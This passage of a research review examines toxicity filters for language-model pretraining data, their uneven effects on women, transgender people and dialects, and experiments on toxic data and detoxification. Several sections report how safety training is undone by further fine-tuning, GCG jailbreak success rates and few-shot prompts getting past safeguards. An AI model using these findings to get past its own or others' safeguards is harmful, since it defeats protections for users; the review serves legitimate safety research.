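C4's word-list filter treats both sentences alike and deletes the whole page. Dolma's filter deletes only sentences that score above 0.4, so here it would delete the short sentence and keep the rest of the page, including the long one. But fastText still takes little account of context, so a short harmless sentence with a word such as "gay" can score as toxic.

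Dolma's builders compared two thresholds by training 1.2-billion-parameter models on the filtered text. A threshold of 0.4 removed 5.5% to 7.3% of the text, and one of 0.0004 removed 29.1% to 34.9%. The stricter threshold generally gave better benchmark results, but they chose 0.4 to keep enough text. Their filters for quality, content and duplicates overlapped very little, so combining them removed more text than expected.

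These benchmarks tested skills such as question answering and common-sense reasoning, and Dolma's builders do not report how toxic the models' output was. The strict threshold gave better results, whereas Welbl and colleagues found that strict filtering lowered accuracy on LAMBADA. Dolma's builders removed sentences instead of whole documents and trained each test model on at most 150 billion tokens, so the strict threshold probably still left enough text to train these models.

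### Queer terms on word lists

The word lists differ in which groups they name. Ramesh, Kumar and KhudaBukhsh (2022), in *Revisiting Queer Minorities in Lexicons*, compared twelve English lists of inappropriate words with 115 terms for gender and sexual minorities. Two annotators, one of whom identified as queer, classed 28 of these terms as pejorative and the other 87 as not.

C4's list contained five of the 28 pejorative terms and none of the non-pejorative ones. The Carnegie Mellon list, which Ngo and colleagues adapted for their own filter, contained 13 pejorative terms and 14 non-pejorative ones. Across the twelve lists, "gay" and "queer" appeared more often than "whores".

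The lists also differed from one another. Together, the twelve covered only 47 of the 115 terms. Experts had vetted three of the lists, and four came with no explanation of how their compilers had chosen the words.

Ramesh and colleagues worry that a list containing both "gay" and slurs against gay people treats the targets of abuse like the abuse. C4's list does not do this, but it still removed many pages about sexual orientation because they contained other words on the list. Counting the identity words on a list is therefore a poor way to predict whose pages it will remove.

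### Filters that do not target toxicity

Dropping the word list also leaves the other filters in place. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) studied six text-quality filters and four language detectors. They collected 10.3 million websites with a page about their creators, extracted the creators' interests, occupations and locations from that page, and tested the filters on another page from each site.

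One of the filters was DeepMind's set of rules for its Gopher model. RefinedWeb, Dolma and FineWeb all adopted these rules, which check features such as length, repetition and the presence of common English words. The rules removed 19% of pages from sites about law and 47% from a group of sites that Lucy and colleagues labelled "fashion, women". Many pages in the second group were from online shops and had product names but few full sentences, so the higher removal rate is not evidence that the rules target writing by women.

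Other quality filters score a page by its similarity to text that developers consider good. Lucy and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's filter for GPT-3, which used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as examples of good text. Removing the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages eliminated 33% of home inspectors' pages. Pages from less prestigious occupations tended to score slightly lower.

The language detectors tended to give low scores to sites from Asia. One of them, CLD2, removed pages associated with Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages were partly in another language, and others were in English but contained foreign names that caused detection errors. The difference remained after Lucy and colleagues accounted for subject and length.

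They did not look at race or gender, because people state these less often on such pages. Penedo and colleagues provide some evidence on dialect. They made FineWeb-Edu by keeping only the 1.3 trillion tokens of FineWeb that a classifier rated most educational. A model trained on it predicted tweets in African American English (AAE) less well than a model trained on FineWeb, and also did worse on text from 4chan and Gab, two platforms known for hate speech. Filtering for educational writing can thus remove both a dialect and hostile text, even if no one intended to remove either.

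### Women and men named in filtered sentences

Stranisci and Hardmeier tested the toxicity filters on five samples of about 103,000 English documents each from the August 2024 Common Crawl snapshot. They identified people named in the text and looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, the database linked to Wikipedia. They divided origins into Western and post-colonial, and counted some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as post-colonial.

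The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Dolma's classifier" is a fastText hate speech classifier from the Dolma corpus's tools, and profanity-check is another open classifier.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
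| Dolma's classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |
| Perspective, 0.8 or more | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

C4's word list removed mentions of Western women 1.8 times as often as mentions of Western men. The ratio was about 3 for Dolma's classifier and 4.2 for profanity-check, but the classifiers removed far less overall. The word list removed about 420 out of 10,000 mentions of Western women, while Dolma's classifier removed about 90.

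These losses barely change women's share of the mentions. Stranisci and Hardmeier found that women made up 21.5% of mentions before filtering, 21.2% after filtering with the word list and 21.4% after filtering with Dolma's classifier. Most of the imbalance existed before filtering, although the counts exaggerate it because Wikidata lists more men than women.

C4's actual loss was probably larger because its builders deleted whole pages, while Stranisci and Hardmeier removed only the matching sentences. Some of the removal was intended. Among Western women in the removed sentences, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which was not among the five most common before filtering.

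The most frequent matches show how crude the lists are. C4's list most often matched "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". Every sentence in the test named a person, so some of the matches for "dick" were probably the name Dick. The most frequent Hatebase matches included "married to" and "of white", which are not slurs.

The classifiers also disagreed about which sentences to remove. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. Quality filters could not replace either classifier. One trained to prefer text like Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences, but only about 10% of those that one of the toxicity filters had flagged.

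### Four filters and three guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues extended this work to transgender people and to more regions of the world in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026). They searched 102,727 documents from the same snapshot for sentences that mention a gender identity, a nationality or a person whose gender or country of birth they could look up.

They tested C4's word list, the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier and HateBERT, a language model trained further on posts from Reddit communities banned for abuse. They also tested three guardrails, models that check a chatbot's prompts or answers: Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the research model MD-Judge. The table gives the percentage of sentences each system flagged. "Cisgender" means not transgender.

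| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |
| Hatebase list | 5.7 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0 | 20.5 | 23.5 | 25.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama Guard | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |

C4's list and all three guardrails flagged transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, and mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The Hatebase list flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to a lack of words about transgender people among its slurs. Dolma's classifier and HateBERT showed little difference. Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalized groups too often, but their figures don't support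 this for the Hatebase list, Dolma's classifier or HateBERT.

They also measured how far the systems agreed, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c),

where a is the share of sentences on which two systems agree and c is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. C4's list reached 0.50 with both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard and 0.25 with Llama Guard. The other three filters agreed only weakly with every guardrail.

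Modern guardrails agree more with a word list from 2012 than with trained toxicity classifiers, probably because the list and the guardrails both flag sexual content. A developer who filtered a corpus with such a guardrail might therefore remove much of the same text as the word list would, while using far more compute.

### What the percentages can and cannot show

Stranisci and colleagues calculated the rates in the table on 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so the rates do not measure how often the filters flag text on the web. This is why C4's list flags 47% of sentences about men in this set, while in Stranisci and Hardmeier's test it removed only about 2%.

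This selection can create a difference between groups even when a filter treats them equally. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 sentences about each of two groups, and the word list flags 200 sentences about each. If the other filters flag another 200 sentences about the first group but 60 about the second, the list accounts for 50% of the flagged sentences about the first group and 77% about the second. These shares are close to those for cisgender and transgender mentions, even though the list in this example removes 2% of the sentences about each group.

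There may still be a real difference, and the C4 audit gives reason to expect one. But a developer can't use the ratio of 76.8 to 48.5 to estimate how much more text about transgender people the list would remove from a corpus.

The four filters' rates for cisgender mentions add up to 77.3%. If every sentence in the set had been flagged by at least one filter, they would add up to 100% or more. Either the set contains sentences that no filter flagged, or some of the rates are wrong.

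The most extreme result was for Central America. C4's list flagged 99.3% of the sentences in this category, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%, while Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%. Stranisci and colleagues do not report how many sentences the category contains, but they say that each region they analysed had at least 50 and that all seventeen together had 9,975. The Central American category must contain at least 400, because the Hatebase list flagged 0.2% of it, and one flagged sentence out of fewer than 400 would round to at least 0.3%.

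So the 99.3% figure is unlikely to be due to a tiny sample. It could still come from a few websites, since sentences from one page often use the same words, and the confidence intervals for these rates are calculated as if every sentence were independent. Pornographic sites that sort videos by nationality, for example, would produce this pattern. Until someone checks which documents the sentences came from, the figure is weak evidence of how the list affects ordinary writing about Central America.

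### What people would have kept

Stranisci and colleagues then asked two linguistics students to read 500 sentences and decide whether to remove each one. The students weighed the harm of keeping each sentence against the harm of removing it, instead of judging whether it was toxic. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged.

Their reasons included keeping practical information, such as a description, flagged by Dolma's classifier, of how doctors examine warts. They also wanted to keep political opinions and mentions of groups that might otherwise be missing. Opinions differed on advertisements for sex work. The researchers counted 41 sentences marked for removal because they presented sex workers as goods, and 22 marked for keeping because removal would make sex workers less visible.

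The 88.5% is not the filters' error rate, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are more likely to be doubtful cases than sentences that every system flags. The two students also agreed on only 85% of their answers (κ = 0.46), so combining their answers differently could change the result by several points. And they judged single sentences, although a sentence that looks harmless may come from a page that most people would remove.

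The test suggests that many flagged sentences are worth keeping, as the audit of C4 also found. To measure how many, researchers would need a random sample of flagged text and a larger, more varied group of readers.

### Classifiers compared with the word list

Dolma's classifier removes less text than the word list and distributes the losses differently across groups. It removed less than a quarter as many mentions of Western women as the word list did, but the relative gap between women and men was larger. In the 2026 study, unlike the word list, it did not flag transgender mentions more often than cisgender ones, but it flagged 50.9% of mentions of people questioning their gender, compared with 23.5% of mentions of men.

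These results do not generalize to all classifiers. Profanity-check had an even larger relative gap between women and men, Perspective had almost none at a threshold of 0.8, and the guardrails showed largely the same pattern as the word list.

None of these audits measured how much AAE the newer filters remove from a corpus, although the removal of AAE was the largest disparity in C4. Stranisci and Hardmeier mention that Dolma's builders tested their classifier on different English dialects, which few other developers have done.

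*Not Safe for All* (2026) tests filters that check prompts for image generators, comparing prompts in standard American English with versions in other dialects that have the same meaning. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in AAE and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only about 8% in Jamaican English. Another filter caught fewer toxic prompts when they were in dialect. If used on a training corpus, the first filter would delete more harmless writing in AAE than in standard English, and the second would leave in more of the abuse written in dialect.

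## Whether models behave better for having seen toxic text, 2022 to 2026

Word blocklists and continued pretraining on nontoxic text are both based on the assumption that reducing a model's exposure to toxic text improves it. Since 2022, several teams have tested the opposite idea, that exposure to toxic text can help. A model that has seen few toxic examples may be bad at recognising toxicity, which matters when developers use it to find abuse for moderation. This may also affect the model's own output, because many methods that developers apply after pretraining push a model away from text that it internally represents as toxic, and they may work less well if that representation is poor.

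Rathi and Radford (2026) write in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most frontier laboratories still use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. They cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta but don't say how much toxic text these filters remove.

### The case for leaving toxic text out

No prompt or attack can make a model produce what it never learned. Methods applied after pretraining often suppress toxic behaviour without removing what produces it, as Lee and colleagues found with DPO.

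Training on harmless data can bring unwanted behaviour back, even when nobody is trying to break a model's safety training. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on unfiltered text, then trained it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It complied with few harmful requests at first, but with 38.8% after a little further training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

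The argument for removing toxic text is strongest for models whose parameters are public, because anyone can download such a model and train it further. If the model had learned nothing toxic from its training data, someone who wanted it to produce toxic text would first have to collect examples and train the model on them.

All this assumes that a filter can keep a model from learning toxicity, which no filter has yet done. A model trained on Welbl and colleagues' most strictly filtered version of C4 still often produced toxic text when given toxic prompts.

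### A toxic corpus as something to steer against

*Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* describes a way to use toxic text without training the final model on it. The researchers scored a third of OpenWebText with Perspective and trained copies of the smallest GPT-2 on its least toxic 2% and 5% and on its most toxic 2% and 5%. The most toxic 2% had an average toxicity score of 0.66.

Like Liu and colleagues, they then ran a toxic copy alongside the model they wanted to detoxify. Let p be the probability that this model gives a word and q the probability that the toxic copy gives it. If q is larger, the software multiplies p by

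exp(−100(q − p)).

The rule works best on common toxic words. If a swear word has a probability of 5% in the model and 20% in the toxic copy, the rule multiplies its probability by exp(−15), which reduces it to almost zero. A rarer insult with probabilities of 0.1% and 1% keeps about 41% of its probability, even though it is ten times as likely in the toxic copy and the swear word is only four times as likely.

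The table shows the percentage of continuations that were toxic on about 1,200 prompts. In tests by Gehman and colleagues, every model had produced toxic text in response to each of these prompts.

| Model to detoxify | On its own | With copy trained on most toxic 5% | With copy trained on most toxic 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unchanged | 38.9% | 29.5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-2 trained on least toxic 2% | 16.5% | 9.2% | 8.8% |
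| GPT-2 trained on least toxic 5% | 11.2% | 6.1% | 5.8% |

Nontoxic training accounted for most of the reduction, lowering the toxicity rate from 38.9% to 11.2%. This is a relative fall of 71% (the paper's figure of 27% is in percentage points). Steering away from a toxic copy of the model lowered the rate by at most 24% on its own, but it halved the toxicity that remained after nontoxic training.

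Training on the least toxic 5% also worked better than training on the least toxic 2%, although the 5% was slightly more toxic on average. It contained 2.5 times as much text, so three passes through it trained the model for longer. More training can evidently outweigh stricter selection.

The paper reports no measure of fluency, so steering may have made the models' text worse as well as less toxic. The experiment shows that toxic text is useful to developers, but it doesn't test whether the model itself should train on such text, because only the separate copy did.

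### Models trained at several toxicity thresholds

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* reports a more direct test. The researchers trained 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch on C4 and on the Pile, a corpus drawn from 22 sources including books, research papers and code. They removed documents scoring above various Perspective toxicity thresholds. They also tried an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

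The researchers tested how well each model recognised toxic text by training it further on labelled examples from three collections of offensive or hateful text. They tested general ability with question-answering tasks. The table gives results for C4. The two columns for prompts appear to show toxicity probabilities, and the last two show the average change relative to the unfiltered model.

| Filter on C4 | Text kept | Toxic prompts | Nontoxic prompts | Recognition | Question answering |
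|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse: least toxic removed | 92.2% | 87.8% | 49.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| None | 100% | 84.6% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Scores up to 0.7 | 85.8% | 71.3% | 34.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Scores up to 0.5 | 75.8% | 65.2% | 30.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Scores up to 0.3 | 60.8% | 55.0% | 19.8% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4's word list | 78.6% | 74.7% | 31.8% | −1.8% | not given |

Stricter filtering lowered both toxic output and recognition of toxic text, but most of the differences in recognition are small. The researchers trained each model only once, and their two sets of results for unfiltered C4 differ by 1.9 points on one recognition test. A change of one or two points could therefore be chance.

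The only clear loss came with the strictest filter on DynaHate, a collection of statements written to fool hate speech classifiers. The score fell from 84.2 to 75.6 in one round of DynaHate and from 89.0 to 82.1 in another. It fell by less than two points on the two other collections. A model may easily learn to detect obvious abuse from a few thousand labelled examples but need to have seen more hostile writing to detect disguised abuse.

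The researchers suggest that question answering may have declined simply because the models had less text to train on. Toxic documents in these corpora also tended to score higher for quality, partly because books contain strong language and sex scenes. A toxicity filter therefore removes some of the best writing, and losing that writing may contribute more to the decline than losing its toxicity. Filtering C4 for quality instead slightly raised average question-answering performance, even though it removed 54% of the text, but it also increased toxic output.

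The row for the word list shows the effect of Google's list alone, which the other studies did not isolate, because the version of C4 used here still contained the pages that the list removes. Applying the list deleted 21.4% of the text, which matches Dodge and colleagues' token counts. Applying the list also lowered the implied rate of toxic continuations by about 26% on toxic prompts and 29% on nontoxic ones.

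Filtering C4 with Perspective at a threshold of 0.5 removed slightly more text and lowered those rates by about 43% and 34%. On the Pile, however, the word list deleted less text than the strictest Perspective filter and still gave a lower toxicity probability on toxic prompts (76.1% compared with 78.5%). The word list is crude in that it removes harmless pages, but it reduces toxic output about as well as some classifier filters.

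The researchers recommend that developers prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text during pretraining, since later methods can reduce toxic output. That advice depends on those methods working at least as well on a model trained with more toxic text, but the researchers did not test this.

### Adding 4chan posts and then steering

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this question in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models with the Olmo design on about 20 billion tokens of C4 plus text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. They kept the amount of C4 constant, raised the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and trained each model twice.

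Their reasoning starts from how a network stores concepts. It represents many concepts as directions in a space with fewer dimensions than there are concepts, so the directions overlap. They define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all j ≠ i,

where each v is a direction of length 1. If toxicity and some harmless concept have an entanglement of 0.8, then shifting the model by one unit against toxicity also shifts it by 0.8 units along the harmless concept. Steering hard enough to remove toxicity would then damage other abilities.

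In a toy network with four dimensions and twelve patterns to store, rare patterns became less entangled as the researchers added examples of them. They expected 4chan text to make toxicity less entangled in a real model. To check this, they trained simple classifiers on the activations of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text. With 25% 4chan text in the training data, these classifiers were about one percentage point better on average at recognising toxic statements, and more heads had especially accurate classifiers.

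Steering shifted the activations of the 30 chosen heads away from toxicity while the model generated text. The table gives Perspective toxicity scores (0 to 100) for prompts from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, and the loss on ordinary web text.

| Training text | Later method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
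| C4 | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| C4 | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 | DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| With 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| With 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| With 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| With 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| With 10% 4chan | DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

The model trained with 4chan text was much more toxic than the C4 model before detoxification, but less toxic after the same detoxification method was applied to both. With steering, results were best when 4chan text made up 10% of the training data, and toxicity rose again above that share.

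The same steering strength did more damage to the 4chan model, though, so it is fairer to compare the two models at the same loss. Strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss to 3.23, which nearly doubles its perplexity. At a loss of 2.65, interpolating between the C4 model's results gives a toxicity score of about 34 on ToxiGen, compared with 16 for the 4chan model. At a loss of 2.85, the C4 model scores about 21 and the 4chan model about 8.

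On RealToxicityPrompts, the 4chan model loses most of its advantage. At a loss of 2.65, the C4 model would score about 24 and the 4chan model about 20, and at 2.85 both would score between 14 and 15. ToxiGen's toxic statements attack social groups, and so does much of the text on 4chan, so adding 4chan text may have helped mainly with that kind of abuse.

DPO provides stronger evidence. It left the C4 model's score on RealToxicityPrompts at 29.7 but lowered the 4chan model's to 13.0, with almost the same loss. The trend was much weaker with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers: the C4 model scored 28.0 and the 4chan model 25.8.

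Li and colleagues also tested resistance to GCG, an attack that searches for strings of characters that make a model comply with a harmful request. With strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the C4 model and 38.5% against the 4chan model. The gap could be due to chance. The 4chan model's higher loss may also have made some of its answers too incoherent to count as harmful.

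The researchers call their work a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, but their experiment leaves much unresolved. Their "clean" corpus was C4, which still contains many toxic pages, so they compared some toxic text with much more of it. They don't report training a model on the same amount of polite forum posts, which would show whether toxicity or simply conversational text made the difference. The benefit also disappears when the steering is switched off, and the model is then about 50% more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts than one trained on C4 alone.

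### Safe text only, rewritten text and warning tags

Maini and colleagues studied what to do with harmful text rather than how much of it to keep. They scored each web document from 0 (safe) to 5 with both a language model and a smaller classifier, and used the higher score. They then pretrained models on different versions of the corpus, gave each model the same instruction and safety training, trained it further on GSM8K, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

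| Pretraining text | Harmful requests complied with |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only documents scoring 0 | 43.8% |
| Also rewritten versions of documents scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| Also refusals based on documents scoring 4 or 5 | 25.1% |
| Also moral lessons based on the same documents | 20.0% |
| Also warning tags on unsafe text | 8.4% |

Another language model wrote the rewritten versions, which explained the harmful material in a safer setting. For example, it turned a web page about a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child. The refusals were dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other declines and explains why. Unlike Shao and colleagues, Maini and colleagues trained models from scratch on the rewritten text.

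The tag is a special token inserted at random into unsafe passages, at 5% of positions. When the model writes, software can follow several possible continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the tag. Because the tag marks only unsafe text, it carries more information than Gehman and colleagues' "nontoxic" marker. Adding the tag only during instruction training was much less effective, with about 30% compliance after GSM8K.

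Maini and colleagues conclude from the rise to 43.8% that a model trained only on safe text never learns how to respond to unsafe patterns. That is possible, but keeping only documents that score 0 also removes most sensitive subjects and a lot of factual knowledge. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on everything except the worst documents, those scoring 4 or 5, which are the ones most developers would remove. It is therefore better evidence about extreme filtering than about a typical toxicity filter.

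The large improvements came from adding text that shows a model what to do. Refusals and moral lessons would probably help a model trained on unfiltered text too, so the table can't show how much the harmful originals matter. The outcome measured was compliance with harmful requests, such as requests for help with fraud or hacking, and a model that refuses all of these can still insult people.

### Knowledge and tendencies

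Filtering has worked much better against dangerous scientific knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing text about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their strongest filter was a blocklist of technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant documents. It removed every pretraining document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. A milder version passed some of the matching documents to a classifier and kept those it judged harmless.

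The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed material, but their scores on unrelated tests did not drop. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing subject, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt.

These results seem to contradict the experiments in which filtering harmful text made models harder to control. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that the results differ because the filters remove different things. In their account, knowledge of how to modify a virus is precise and comes from a small number of documents, so a model can't reconstruct it once they are gone. Toxicity is a tendency that needs no precise knowledge, so a model that learned ordinary English from polite text can still write "Your kind ruins every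 town it moves into".

Rathi and Radford also tested how filtering affects knowledge. They removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using a classifier that judged individual tokens. In the most thorough version, they replaced each medical token with a placeholder. The largest model then predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the equivalent figure was about 1/30. Both methods became more effective as the models grew.

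Losing knowledge did not necessarily make the models harder to control. When Rathi and Radford trained them to refuse health questions but answer others, the model trained without medical tokens refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and rarely refused anything else. They explain that such a model only has to detect unfamiliar words. That wouldn't work for toxicity, because most words in a toxic sentence also occur in harmless ones.

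### What would refute the distinction

The study of dangerous biology differed from the studies of toxic or harmful text in more than its subject. It used a larger model, a filter aimed at one narrow topic, and tests of factual knowledge. The other studies used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and broader filters, and they measured what the models wrote. Any of these differences might explain why the effects of one kind of filtering lasted and those of the other didn't.

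The closest to a direct comparison is O'Brien and colleagues' retest of models from *Safety Pretraining*. Filtered models were not consistently harder to corrupt with further training than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples of bad behaviour also got past their safeguards. These results fit the distinction, but they again concern harmful requests.

A better test would measure how quickly toxicity returns after filtering. Researchers could train one copy of a model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then train both on increasing amounts of abusive text until they were equally toxic. If the filtered model needed hundreds of millions of tokens to catch up, as models do when relearning filtered biology, toxicity would behave like knowledge and the distinction between the two would fail. Catching up after only a few thousand examples would strongly support the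 distinction.

It would also fail if filtered knowledge came back easily in other fields. The results for medicine are already mixed on control. The model trained without medical documents learned to refuse poorly, turning down ordinary requests almost as often as health questions, while the model trained without medical tokens did not have this problem. Whether a filter makes a model harder to control may therefore depend on how it removes text as well as what it removes.

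Some toxicity requires special knowledge. Extremists use numbers, symbols and invented words as coded insults, and a model can't guess their meaning from ordinary English. If the distinction between knowledge and tendencies is right, filtering should durably remove a model's knowledge of these codes but leave plain hostility easy to restore. Testing the two separately would show whether "toxicity" is one tendency or a mixture of tendencies and vocabulary. If it is a mixture, a word list could permanently remove part of it.
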